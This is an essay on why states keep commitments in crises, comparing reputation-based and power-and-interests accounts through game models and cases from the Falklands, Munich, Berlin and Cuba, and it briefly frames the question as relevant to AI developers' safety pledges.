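# Reputation versus power and interests: why states keep commitments in international crises, and what this suggests about AI developers' safety pledges

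## Commitment, credibility, resolve and reputation

In April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentine governments had claimed for decades. The military junta in Buenos Aires was confident that Britain would not respond with force. Britain sent a naval task force and retook the islands by mid-June.

The junta had misjudged whether another state would stand by a commitment. Scholars of international relations have argued since the early Cold War about how states make such judgments. Some hold that states keep commitments to protect their reputation, and that other states judge them by their record. Others hold that both depend on present power and interests. The answer matters because governments have entered wars, and stayed in them, to protect a reputation. The same question now comes up about companies that develop artificial intelligence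 (AI), some of which have publicly promised to add safeguards or stop if a model turns out to be dangerous.

### The terms

A *commitment* is a threat or promise to act in a stated way if a stated event occurs. For example, the members of NATO, the alliance of North American and European states, have each promised to treat an armed attack on any member as an attack on all. A commitment can also be implicit. Britain governed the Falklands and kept a few dozen marines there, which implied that it would defend the islands.

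*Credibility* is an observer's estimate of how likely a state is to carry out a commitment, so the same commitment can be highly credible in one capital and much less so in another. Britain's implicit commitment to defend the Falklands had little credibility in Buenos Aires, but Britain fought to retake the islands.

*Resolve* is how far a state will risk war to get what it wants in a dispute. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) adopts this definition from the political scientist Jonathan Mercer. A small country that avoids most quarrels but would fight a much larger neighbour for its only port has high resolve over the port. *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe, 2012) defines resolve as the probability that a state will escalate to war, given that it is already in a crisis over a particular issue. This condition matters because powerful states get into more crises. A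 weak state that picks few fights may still be more resolved than a powerful one once it is in a crisis.

*Reputation* is a belief about an actor's trait or tendency that observers draw from its past behaviour. A government that has repaid its debts through several recessions, for example, has a reputation as a good borrower. In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) advise writers to specify what the reputation is for and who holds the belief. Two kinds matter most in crises. A *reputation for resolve* is a belief about whether a state will risk war. Argentine ministers thought Britain irresolute about its colonies because it had given way over others. A *reputation for reliability* is a belief that a state will keep its promises to partners. A country that sent troops the last time an ally called has such a reputation. A state can have either without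 the other, for instance if it fights hard for its own border but does not help its partners. Most of the research concerns resolve, and *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) criticises this narrow focus.

*Power* is the material ability to carry out a commitment, and *interests* are the value of what is at stake in the present dispute. In the 1982 Falklands crisis, Britain's power was a fleet that could fight thousands of miles from home, and its interest was the value it placed on the islands and their inhabitants.

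Deterrence is the use of threats to dissuade someone from acting. *General deterrence* discourages a challenge before any crisis begins. Morgan (2009), in *General deterrence*, says it exists when one side would consider attacking if a suitable occasion arose, the other keeps forces and warns that it would hit back, and the would-be attacker therefore never gets beyond preliminary thoughts. A garrison stationed on a quiet border for thirty years may be providing general deterrence. *Immediate deterrence* discourages an attack once a crisis is under way, as when a government warns a neighbour whose tanks have already moved up to the frontier.

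Argentine officials talked about Britain's record before they invaded. As Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out, a historian who studied only the weeks between the landing and the arrival of the task force would therefore find no direct evidence that the record had mattered.

### The keeper's motive and the observer's inference

Arguments about reputation often conflate the question of why a state keeps a commitment with the question of how other states judge whether it will. The two questions can have different answers.

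For his doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), the political scientist Daryl Press studied American and British archives on the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. Officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations. But if Press read the files correctly, they did not use the Soviet Union's past behaviour to estimate whether it would act on its threats, even though Moscow had repeatedly made threats and then backed down.

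In the Falklands dispute, by contrast, Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, relied on Britain's past behavior. He reasoned that Britain would negotiate, since it had bargained over its colonial disputes after the Suez crisis of 1956 without using force, most recently in Rhodesia. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo write in *What American Credibility Myth?*, an essay for the magazine War on the Rocks, that this inference failed because the British did not think of the Falklands as a colony. Whatever weight Britain gave to its reputation, it also cared about these islands in a way that he could not have learned from the earlier cases.

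So evidence about whether leaders care about their reputations is weak evidence about whether observers judge states by their past behavior, and vice versa. A cabinet minute full of anxiety about looking weak is evidence of the leaders' motives, but it doesn't show that any adversary was judging them by their record. There is little dispute about motive. Dafoe and colleagues observe that even the scholars who doubt that observers judge states by their past accept that many leaders care a great deal about their reputations.

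Officials in the same government can also have different motives. Casler (2021) describes the American debate in the late 1940s over sending troops to Greece. Diplomats, from Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson down, argued from reputation. They called Greece a test of American credibility and feared that other countries would fall after it like dominoes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and George Marshall, a general who had become secretary of state, agreed that Greece mattered to American interests in the region. But they objected on grounds of power, because the United States lacked the spare forces to intervene without endangering other commitments or mobilising for war.

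### When it pays to stand firm

A little arithmetic shows when reputation changes the keeper's decision. Suppose a state must either concede or stand firm, and that standing firm means fighting. Let p be the chance that it prevails, V the value of the stake, C the cost of fighting, and R the future value of the reputation that it protects by standing firm. Conceding counts as zero, so every other quantity is a gain or loss relative to giving way. A state that fights wins V with probability p and otherwise wins nothing; it pays C in either case, and it keeps R. It should stand firm if

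pV − C + R > 0.

Suppose a state has promised to defend a partner's islet. The islet is worth 100 units to the state, which has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would cost it 80 units. Then pV − C is 60 − 80, or −20, so the state should give way if only the islet matters. If keeping its reputation is worth another 35 units to the state, adding this R brings the total to +15, and it should fight.

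If the attacker instead lands on the state's own coast, where the stake is worth 400 and the harm from war would be 150, the sum without R at the same odds is 240 − 150, or +90. The state fights whether it values its reputation at 35 or at nothing. R can also be too small to make fighting worthwhile. If the chance of saving the islet drops to 10 percent, the sum without R is −70, and adding 35 for reputation still leaves it negative. R changes the decision only when fighting would be a net loss without it and that loss is smaller than R.

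Real leaders have argued as though they were inside that band. In 431 BCE Sparta demanded that Athens rescind the Megarian Decree, a minor economic measure. Pericles conceded that the matter looked trivial but told the Athenians to refuse, arguing that if they gave in out of fear, Sparta would make a larger demand. Because V was close to zero, his argument depended on R.

In a draft memo of March 1965, *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam*, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense under Lyndon Johnson, assigned percentages to American aims in the war: 70 percent to avoid a humiliating defeat that would hurt the country's reputation as a guarantor, 20 percent to keep territory from China, and 10 percent to let the South Vietnamese live better and more freely. These percentages are weights on aims, not estimates of R, but they strongly suggest that he thought R was the largest term.

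R is nonetheless the hardest of the four to estimate, because it requires guessing what other people will conclude and how they will act on it. If future adversaries ignore the record, R is zero, however large a leader believes it is, so a state can fight for a reputation that nobody is assessing. R also depends on how observers explain what they see. To limit the damage of a failure in South Vietnam, McNaughton suggested, among other things, publicising how unusual the case was, so that other governments would draw fewer lessons from it.

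Fighting does not always help a state deter future challengers. Treisman (2004) points out that war uses up resources the state would need against the next challenger. If that loss outweighs the gain in reputation, even a highly resolved state may sensibly appease, and observers who understand this will not take appeasement as a sign of weakness. Schwartz, in *Dovish Reputation Theory*, goes further and argues that fighting to demonstrate resolve can backfire, which would make R negative.

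The rule leaves out a possibility that matters a lot in practice: the adversary may give way before any fighting starts. The state then gets V without incurring C. If the chance of this is q, the value of standing firm becomes qV + (1 − q)(pV − C) + R. For the islet with the original odds and R set to zero, any q above one in six makes standing firm worthwhile. An adversary is more likely to give way if it finds the commitment credible, so a state may keep a credible commitment that it would abandon if it were sure of having to fight.

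### Two positions, and how far they overlap

On the reputational view, which owes most to the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling, a state's commitments are interdependent. Observers cannot see resolve directly, and any government can claim to have it, so they look at what the state has done before. They expect a state that has backed down to do so again, so they challenge it more readily and demand more of it than they would of a state that has stood firm. In the strong version of this view, observers apply these lessons across regions, issues and adversaries, so a state's conduct in a territorial dispute in Asia shapes what a different opponent expects of it in Europe. It follows that a state should sometimes fight over something worth little in itself to protect its reputation.

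Press's rival view, which he calls current calculus theory, is that observers in a crisis look at what the other side can do now and what it stands to lose now. He contrasts this with past actions theory, which holds that leaders go by an adversary's record of keeping or breaking commitments. In current calculus theory, a threat is credible if the state has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"* (Marquez 2014) quotes him as saying that such threats "will be believed even if the country has bluffed in the past". On this view, a state gains no credibility by fighting for its reputation, and should use force only in disputes where it has substantial interests and sufficient power.

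The two sides are less opposed than this makes them look, because resolve itself depends on interests. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo take resolve to consist of how much a state values the stake and how much it minds the cost of fighting, which are V and C in the rule above. An observer who sees a state concede learns that the sum came to zero or less. Since ships and divisions are fairly easy to count beforehand, the observer mostly learns about V and C, either that the state cares less about the issue than the observer had supposed or that it dreads war more. Past behaviour has then changed a belief about interests. In the next crisis the observer may say only that the other side doesn't care enough to fight, without mentioning the earlier concession, and a historian could read that remark as support for either theory.

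Press accepts part of this. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote him as allowing that it would be evidence that reputations matter if a leader used an adversary's history of keeping commitments to assess its interests or power. They object that in his case studies he looks mainly for leaders who explicitly cite past crises, and pays much less attention to this indirect use of an adversary's history.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a state's record should affect the estimate of an observer who already has a good view of its forces and stakes. Current calculus theory implies that it should not, but Dafoe gives a reason to think it might. In his account, much of resolve is determination, meaning how firmly a state holds to a course once it has chosen one, and two states with identical interests can differ in it. Athens debated its policy in the open, so Sparta could see how little the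 Megarian Decree was worth to Athens, but it could not see in advance whether Athens would keep to a position it had taken.

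## The argument that each commitment affects the next

The classic statement of the reputational view is "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling begins by saying that nobody seems to doubt that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard French people doubt that they would defend France. A government hardly needs to prove that it would fight for its own territory, but it does for another country's, because when the moment comes it may prefer not to fight.

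Schelling doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs four of them:

1. Resolve is hidden. A state's word settles little, since states bluff and also make sincere threats that they later abandon.
2. Behaviour reveals resolve.
3. What observers learn in one dispute holds in others.
4. Challengers act on what they have learned.

If all four are true, a stake too small to justify a war by itself can still be worth fighting over, because fighting prevents challenges elsewhere. If any of them is false, R, the reputation term in the rule for standing firm, is zero.

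Korea was Schelling's main example. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Fighting in a Canoe* (2022), he says that the United States lost thirty thousand dead there to save face for itself and the United Nations, not to save South Korea for the South Koreans, and that it was worth it. By "face" he meant this kind of reputation, as distinct from honour or status, and he called it "one of the few things worth fighting over". Schelling also thought that nobody could have predicted with confidence in May 1950 what the United States would do if the South were attacked. In his account, a commitment is less a policy than a prediction about what a government will decide, which the government itself may not know in advance.

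Schelling also imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union take California and then fighting for Texas. This example differs slightly from Korea because Soviet leaders could expect to get Texas without thinking Americans timid. They need only conclude that the line has moved and that whatever principle let them have California applies to Texas too. That inference is strong among places that everyone puts in the same class, such as US states, and weaker elsewhere. Schelling doubted that the United States could ever identify itself with Pakistan as it did with Britain, however many treaties it signed. Much also depends on what each side thinks the other expects. If Soviet leaders would lose respect for American commitments after a failure to defend Pakistan, and Washington knows this, then Washington has to defend Pakistan, and Moscow can work that out.

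Schelling thought a state should be selective about its commitments. He warned that if Congress passed a resolution for every small territory, each resolution would carry less weight. He also thought some retreats did less damage than others. The western powers had a tightly defined commitment to West Berlin but a vague one to the city as a whole, so when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, they could interpret their obligation as not requiring force. Schelling thought this still did the United States some harm, because some people had expected it to act.

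The argument's weak point is its premise that lessons from one dispute carry over to the next. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object in *Revisiting Reputation* that early deterrence theorists largely assumed, rather than argued, that commitments are strongly interdependent. The theory does not imply that a lesson from an old dispute should outweigh the particulars of a new one. Economists later worked out the logic more carefully, but their best-known models rest on the same assumption.

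### Why a weak state might fight like a strong one

The models grew out of a puzzle about a chain store with branches in many towns, where a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give these payoffs. If the rival stays out, it gets 0 and the store gets more than 1. If the rival enters and the store gives way, the rival gets b, a number between 0 and 1, and the store gets 0. If the store instead starts a price war, it loses 1 and the rival gets b − 1, which is a loss.

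The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if all players are rational and fully informed, the store should not fight the first rival, even though fighting seems an obvious way to frighten off the rest. In the last town nobody is left to frighten, so the store gives way and the last rival enters. The store's conduct in the second-to-last town therefore cannot affect what happens in the last one, so it gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters.

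Kreps and Wilson avoid this result by assuming that the rivals see a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to giving way. A weak store now has a reason to fight, because giving way would show that it is weak. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same conclusion at the same time, using models with more institutional detail.

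The doubt can be very small. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, a rival with n towns left, counting its own, enters only if it puts the chance that the store is strong below bⁿ. They work through the case where b is one half and the initial chance is one in ten. The threshold is then 1/2 for the last rival, 1/4 with two towns left, 1/8 with three, and 1/16 with four. One in ten is between 1/16 and 1/8, so only the last three rivals have any reason to enter. In a line of twenty towns, the first seventeen would stay out. When the eighteenth enters, a weak store fights with probability one third. If the store fights, the next rival raises its estimate that the store is strong from 0.10 to 0.25. If it gives way, everyone knows that it is weak, and the last two rivals enter.

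By the same logic, an irresolute government may resist early demands because conceding would reveal that it is irresolute. But if resolute and irresolute governments both resist, observers learn nothing from resistance. If the store fought a rival early in the series, the estimate would stay at exactly one in ten. At this stage the store can lose its reputation but cannot improve it. This fits how officials talk about credibility, as something they are always about to lose, but it doesn't show that they are right.

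Kreps and Wilson also study a version in which a single rival keeps returning and the store is unsure about the rival's payoffs too. Both sides then have a reputation to protect and may keep fighting at a loss, hoping the other will give up. This version is probably closer to a crisis between two states than the original.

### What a refusal reveals

In the chain-store models the defender is one of two types, but many models of bargaining between states let resolve vary along a continuum. *Revisiting Reputation* describes the usual set-up. A challenger makes a demand without knowing how costly the defender finds war. A larger demand gains the challenger more if the defender accepts it, but is more likely to be refused. Each demand has a cutpoint, and defenders with resolve above it refuse while those below it accept. The next challenger can therefore tell from the defender's response which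 side of the cutpoint the defender was on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender's resolve is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the demand has a cutpoint of 40, so defenders below 40 concede and those above it refuse. The average resolve is then 20 among defenders that concede and 70 among those that refuse.

Observers should consider the size of the demand when they judge a state's response. If the demand is so harsh that the cutpoint is 10, nearly every defender refuses, so observers learn very little from a refusal and a great deal from a concession. If the demand is so mild, or the defender so badly placed to resist, that the cutpoint is 90, almost any defender would concede. An observer who counts concessions without considering what was demanded will misjudge what they show.

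A refusal is also less informative if irresolute states have little to lose by refusing too. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a credible signal has to harm a state that is misrepresenting itself, but need not harm an honest one. Refusal can meet this condition because it carries a serious risk for a state that dreads war, while a state that would rather fight than concede loses nothing by refusing. The chain-store models describe what happens when protecting a reputation is worth that risk even to irresolute states.

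### How much carries over

An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on carry-over. A defender is resolute with probability 0.5. Resolute defenders stand firm 90 percent of the time and irresolute ones 30 percent, so before anyone has seen it act, the chance that it stands firm is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Now it backs down. Resolute defenders do this 10 percent of the time and the others 70 percent, so the probability that it is resolute falls to

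0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125.

This is an estimate of the defender's type in that dispute. The type carries over to the next dispute with probability s. Otherwise, the defender's type is drawn again, with a 0.5 probability of being resolute. The probability that the defender stands firm next time is therefore 0.6 − 0.225s if it backed down and 0.6 + 0.15s if it stood firm.

| s | Chance of standing firm next time, after backing down | Chance of standing firm next time, after standing firm |
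|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

A challenger that gains as much if the defender gives way as it loses if the defender stands firm will attack when the chance of standing firm is below 0.5. Whether the same retreat leads this challenger to attack depends on s. It leaves the defender alone if s is 0 and attacks if s is 0.5 or 1, with the switch at about 0.44.

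Even a high s may not change whether the challenger attacks, because that also depends on the challenger's stakes. A challenger that stands to lose twice what it could gain attacks only when the chance that the defender will stand firm is below one third. Even with full carry-over, that chance is 0.375 after the defender has backed down, so the retreat does not lead to an attack. A challenger that could gain twice what it might lose attacks whenever the chance is below two thirds. It would have attacked at 0.6, the chance without any retreat, so backing down makes no difference. Having stood firm would deter this challenger if s is above about 0.44.

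The example's main simplification is that it takes the defender's behaviour as given. An irresolute defender that knew how a retreat would harm it later might stand firm more than 30 percent of the time, as the weak store does. If it stood firm 80 percent of the time, seeing a defender stand firm would raise the probability that the defender is resolute from 0.5 to only about 0.53.

Kreps and Wilson's store is either strong in every town or weak in every town, which amounts to setting s at 1. That may be reasonable for one firm selling the same goods in twenty towns, but it is much less obviously so for a state that faces a border quarrel one year and a threat to an ally on another continent five years later. The scholarly disagreement is largely about the size of s. Schelling's strong claim needs a high s even between such different disputes, while Press's current calculus theory implies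 that s is close to zero or makes no practical difference. Mercer has a separate objection, since he denies that backing down reveals a lack of resolve to an adversary.

The effect of one commitment on the next need not be the same in every case. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expect more carry-over when the countries, the issue and the leaders are the same. Yoder's analysis suggests that carry-over also depends on whether observers can tell which issue a state fought over, and on changes in power. States in a coercive dispute have an incentive to reveal which issues they care about most, since that is where they want concessions. If observers can tell that a state fought because of a particular issue, they should infer less about its resolve on unrelated ones. A rising state that shows high resolve now will probably be even more willing to fight once it is stronger, so its firmness is a fairly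 good guide to its future behavior.

### When disputes are too much alike

In an unpublished paper, *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, Sartori (2016) finds that greater similarity between two disputes makes a state more likely to acquire a reputation in the first that helps it in the second, but only up to a point.

In her model, a challenger makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer in each of two disputes, and a defender that refuses goes to war. Everyone can see part of the defender's willingness to fight. The rest is private, is either high or low, and stays the same in the second dispute with a probability that she varies between one half and one. (If resolute and irresolute defenders are equally common, a probability of one half corresponds to s = 0 and a probability of one to s = 1.) When this probability is too low, standing firm gains the defender nothing, because the next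 challenger makes the same low offer whatever happened in the first dispute.

Above that minimum, more persistence makes reputations less likely to form. A defender earns a reputation for resolve only by refusing an offer that an irresolute defender would accept. Accepting such an offer reveals that a defender is irresolute, and it can then expect a worse offer in the next dispute, so the challenger has to offer enough now to compensate for that. The more certain an irresolute defender is that it will still be irresolute in the next dispute, the more it loses by revealing itself and the more compensation it needs. Eventually the challenger does better by making an offer generous enough that even a resolute defender would accept it. Both types of defender then accept, so no one learns which are resolute.

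Another invented example shows the size of the effect. The prize is worth 100. War is worth 20 to an irresolute defender, 60 to a resolute one and nothing to the challenger, and a payoff in the second dispute counts for 90 percent as much as one in the first. If resolve persists with probability 0.6, the least an irresolute defender will accept is 20 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 40, or 41.6, and the least a resolute one will accept is 74.4. At a persistence of 0.95, these minimums are 54.2 and 61.8. A challenger that thinks the defender 30 percent likely to be resolute, and doesn't expect to meet it again, can offer the lower minimum, which only an irresolute defender would accept, or the higher one, which either type would. At the lower persistence, the low offer is worth about 41 to the challenger on average and the high one about 26, so it makes the low offer and a resolute defender gets the chance to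 refuse. At the higher persistence, the low offer is worth about 32 and the high one about 38, so it makes the high offer.

Sartori also finds that challengers are more willing to gamble when they expect to face the same defender again, because they can use what they learn. She therefore expects reputations to form most often between states that face each other repeatedly and whose resolve is moderately persistent.

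Sartori's result is consistent with Kreps and Wilson's. Their weak store fights to avoid revealing that it is weak, while Sartori asks when a state can persuade others that it is more resolute than they had thought. In her model, such a reputation benefits only a state that later turns out to be irresolute, since one that is still resolute would be just as content to fight as to take the better offer. She says the result is this stark only because the bargaining is take-it-or-leave-it. But it suggests that a strong state might fight for its reputation because it expects to become less willing to fight. She interprets China's shelling of Nationalist-held islands in 1954 this way. Mao Zedong believed that international trends were turning against him and, on the account she cites, wanted to signal that China would not accept an alliance between Taiwan and the United States, but the signal failed.

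The model raises a problem for Schelling's use of Korea. If both sides expect the next dispute to be far larger, even an irresolute defender may value its reputation so highly that it turns down any offer a resolute one would refuse, so the other side learns nothing from a refusal. Sartori concludes that if American leaders fought in Korea with a larger crisis in Europe in mind, they were unlikely to gain a reputation for resolve by fighting there. A reputation a state already has can still help it in a large dispute that nobody expected. She does not test this prediction, which she notes would require detective work on what leaders expected at the time of the earlier crisis.

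## The argument that present power and interests decide credibility

Models of reputation show what an observer could learn from a state's record, but not whether leaders reason this way. Press searched the archives to find out. His 2001 thesis covers the crises over Berlin and Cuba, *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) covers German decisions in the 1930s, and his 2005 book, *Calculating Credibility*, covers all of these cases. An essay in HuffPost points out that he relied on official records instead of public statements, which politicians make to persuade.

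### What each theory predicts

According to HuffPost's summary of current calculus theory, credibility is the product of power and interests, so neither can make up for a lack of the other. In terms of the rule for standing firm, the observer estimates the adversary's pV − C from current evidence.

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth who discloses that she is married to Press, illustrated the difference after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. If Chinese leaders judged by past actions, they would conclude from the fact that Barack Obama had not bombed Syria that he would not defend Japan. If they judged by power and interests, they would say that the US Seventh Fleet could sink their navy and that Washington had a strong interest in helping Japan.

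The two theories predict that officials will say different things in private when they estimate what an adversary will do. If past actions theory is right, they should bring up the adversary's earlier retreats, and officials who disagree should cite different precedents. If current calculus theory is right, they should talk about divisions, missiles and what the adversary stands to lose, and rarely mention its broken promises.

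The theories also predict different changes over time. A retreat should lower a state's credibility under past actions theory even if its forces and stakes stay the same. Under current calculus theory, credibility should follow the forces and the stakes, however bad the record. Applied to Press's cases, this gives:

| Whose credibility, and when | Past actions theory | Current calculus theory |
|---|---|---|
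| Britain and France in German eyes, 1938–39 | Low by spring 1938, and lower after each further concession | High while the Allies are stronger, lower as the balance shifts to Germany |
| The Soviet Union in American and British eyes, Berlin, 1958–61 | Falls each time a deadline passes | Rises with Soviet military power |
| The Soviet Union in American eyes, Cuba, 1962 | Low, after four years of unfulfilled threats | High |

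Press, as quoted by Marquez, limits his claim that power and interests drive credibility with the words "at least during crises". Some critics, however, think crises are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation.

### German assessments of Britain and France, 1938–39

In 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep demilitarised, and in March 1938 it annexed Austria. Britain and France let both moves pass. If past actions theory were right, German leaders should then have dismissed any Allied threat over Czechoslovakia, the next target.

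General Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, warned in several memoranda in the summer of 1938 that attacking Czechoslovakia would bring Britain and France into a war that Germany would lose. He resigned in August. Germany was also under economic strain. The International Churchill Society quotes an October 1938 finding by the Reich Defense Committee that military demands and work on the western fortifications had stretched the economy so far that a catastrophe would have been inevitable if the tension had lasted past 10 October.

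Press found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. Summarising the case in The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'*, Albert Wolf writes that before the annexation of Austria, German decision makers did not dwell on the Allies' failure to act over the Rhineland, and that during the Czechoslovak crisis, Hitler did not seem to dwell on their failure to act over Austria. That crisis ended at Munich in September 1938, when Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, Czechoslovakia's German-speaking border region.

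German fear of the Allies in mid-1938 is the best evidence here for Press's argument, because the Allied record was already poor. But it isn't decisive, because France had a treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia and none to defend Austria. A German general could have taken the record seriously and still thought it was little guide to whether France would defend the Czechs.

The later fall in Allied credibility is much weaker evidence, because both theories predict it. Munich damaged the Allied record and also changed the balance of forces, since Czechoslovakia lost its border defences. Langworth, in an introduction to work by the military historian Williamson Murray, reports that Murray used German and British archives to document enormous shifts in the balance of power in Germany's favour after Munich. A German leader who believed Allied threats less in August 1939 than a year earlier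 may have been responding to the Allies' conduct at Munich, or only to Germany's improved military position.

### "I saw them in Munich"

The best-known evidence against Press is a remark Hitler made to his senior commanders on 22 August 1939, ten days before he invaded Poland. *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)*, a text from the German Foreign Ministry's archives, quotes him as saying, "Our enemies are small fry. I saw them in Munich." The German for "small fry" is *kleine Würmchen*, and the remark is better known by the literal translation, "little worms". Hitler appears to be judging his adversaries' character by how they behaved in the last crisis, just as past actions theory predicts.

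In a different record of the speech, Hitler does base a prediction on Munich. He calls the French and British prime ministers, Daladier and Chamberlain, "poor worms" whom he had dealt with at Munich, and says they will be too cowardly to attack and will not go beyond a blockade. But this version is less reliable. The Nuremberg prosecutors had a copy and chose not to offer it in evidence, though they did use the other text.

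According to Wolf, Press answers that Hitler did make the remark about Munich, but that he and his officers reasoned mostly from the military balance. The archive text supports this. The remark takes up two short sentences, whereas Hitler discusses the military balance in detail. He tells the commanders that Britain could send at most three divisions to the Continent, that it had only 150 anti-aircraft guns, and that its navy would not be substantially stronger before 1941 or 1942. He calls French artillery obsolete and thinks an attack from the Maginot line, the French border fortifications, is impossible. He says a blockade would fail because the East would supply Germany with grain, cattle and coal. He also compares the stakes, saying that Germany had nothing to lose while its opponents would risk a great deal for little gain.

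But counting sentences is a crude test, and Hitler uses the record elsewhere in the speech. He reminds the commanders of his earlier gambles, of which he calls the move into the Rhineland the most dangerous. He also complains that after the Czechoslovak settlement many Germans told English people that Britain had lost its nerve and capitulated too soon, and says this explains Britain's present "propaganda war" about its rearmament. So he sees British announcements in 1939 partly as an attempt to repair the impression left by Munich, and discounts them for that reason.

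Hitler could have read Munich as a British attempt to gain time to rearm. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?: The Logic of British Appeasement in the 1930s* describes appeasement as a strategy that can include making concessions for this purpose. On that reading, he would have expected a tougher Britain a year later. But he considered British rearmament and concluded that there was very little of it.

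Hitler also had a reason to choose arguments that would persuade his generals. He opened by saying he wanted to strengthen their confidence, and numbers of divisions and guns would probably do that better than his opinion of Chamberlain. The speech is therefore an imperfect guide to what convinced Hitler himself.

Press still seems right about the relative weight of the arguments. The rest of Hitler's speech would lead to the same conclusion without the Munich remark. It is hard to imagine Hitler invading just because of what he had seen at Munich if the British army had not been weak and Germany had not been about to sign a pact with Stalin. But the speech doesn't support the stronger claim that the West's record played no part. Hitler saw a great probability that the West would stay out, but Britain and France declared war on 3 September.

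### What German leaders learned from British diplomacy

*How Germany Weighed British Resolve in 1938–1939* (Trager, 2017) covers the same period but addresses a different question. It systematically reviews the documents to see how the German high command reacted to British threats, offers and assurances, from the Czechoslovak crisis to the outbreak of war.

He thinks the most relevant mechanism is the scope of a demand. Suppose a dispute could leave a state with nothing, a compromise, or everything it wants. If the state would be content with the compromise, insisting on everything is risky, because it may lose the compromise and end up in a war. A state that insists anyway is therefore more likely to be one that would fight. This mechanism can work in private, where a leader who bluffs faces no punishment from the public.

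Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XI-16*, a set of reviews of Trager's book, retell his example from 1859. Austria and Piedmont-Sardinia had forces facing each other, and mediators proposed that both stand down. Austria privately refused and insisted that Piedmont stand down first. The British ambassador gave up hope of a compromise, and the refusal led others to believe that Austria would fight for the larger demand. Offering a compromise, by contrast, convinces the other side that the state will concede something, but may also lead it to expect further concessions.

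Trager chose 1938–39 because it fits this model closely. In the crises over both Czechoslovakia and Poland, the two sides bargained over several recognised settlements, which they ranked in opposite orders. Neither thought the other likely to concede everything. Todd Hall, one of the reviewers, says the evidence across the book appears to support its mechanisms clearly.

This partly fits Press's argument, since a demand made this week is part of the present crisis. But a demand is behaviour from which an observer learns how much the other side cares, not a military capability or a stake. If a message from London could change German officials' view of British interests, it is hard to see why Britain's handing over the Sudetenland could not have changed it too.

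### Soviet threats over Berlin, 1958–61

The Soviet cases test the theories better than the German one, because past behaviour and the balance of power led to opposite predictions. *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959* (George and Smoke, 1974) describes almost ten years without a major crisis over the city after the Soviet blockade ended in 1949, though the Soviets often harassed Western traffic to it. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the United States, Britain and France six months to agree to make West Berlin a demilitarised "free city", and threatened to give East Germany control of the routes to it if they did not.

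The six months ran out in May 1959 and Khrushchev did nothing. When he met John F. Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, he set a new deadline of the end of the year, then dropped it in October. The Berlin Wall went up in between, but the Western garrisons stayed in the city and kept their access.

Under past actions theory, American and British officials should have taken each new threat less seriously than the last. According to Press's thesis, they did the reverse. Soviet credibility grew from 1958 to 1962, through years of threats that Moscow did not carry out. American policy is consistent with this. In July 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more than three billion dollars in extra defence spending and for authority to call up reserves. (He also wanted to show his own resolve, so the request doesn't prove that he thought Khrushchev would act.)

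Press attributes the growth in Soviet credibility to power and interests. Berlin mattered a great deal to Moscow throughout, and Soviet nuclear forces were growing. But in September 1961 US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, far fewer than it had feared. If credibility depended on relative strength, it should have dipped that autumn.

Press's theory can accommodate this if what matters is the adversary's ability to retaliate at all. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), a separate study of the missile crisis, offers some support for this reading. It traces the reasoning of key members of Kennedy's Executive Committee, the group that advised him during the crisis, and finds that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was a crucial predictor of policy choices. Still, "power" could mean either the ratio of forces or the mere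 ability to retaliate, and the theory is testable only if one chooses between these meanings before looking at the case.

### American assessments in the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers spent the following days debating whether to bomb the sites or blockade the island. Much depended on how Khrushchev would respond. Past actions theory predicts that someone would have argued that he had backed down over Berlin in 1959 and 1961 and would do so again.

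According to Press, American officials did not reason this way. They all believed that Soviet credibility was very high and that a wrong move would bring an attack, according to the summary of his paper on the crisis in the blog post *Cuban Missile Crisis and Credibility* (2013).

"Unanimous" is a little too strong, because Kennedy's recordings of the meetings include a dissent. On 19 October Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the Soviets could not let the United States destroy their missiles and kill a lot of Russians without responding, and that if they did not act in Cuba they would act in Berlin. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, doubted that there would be any reprisal, provided that Washington made clear it would fight for Berlin. His dissent still supports Press's argument, because he reasoned from what the Soviets would face if they moved on Berlin. He did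 not cite Khrushchev's missed deadlines, though they would have helped his case.

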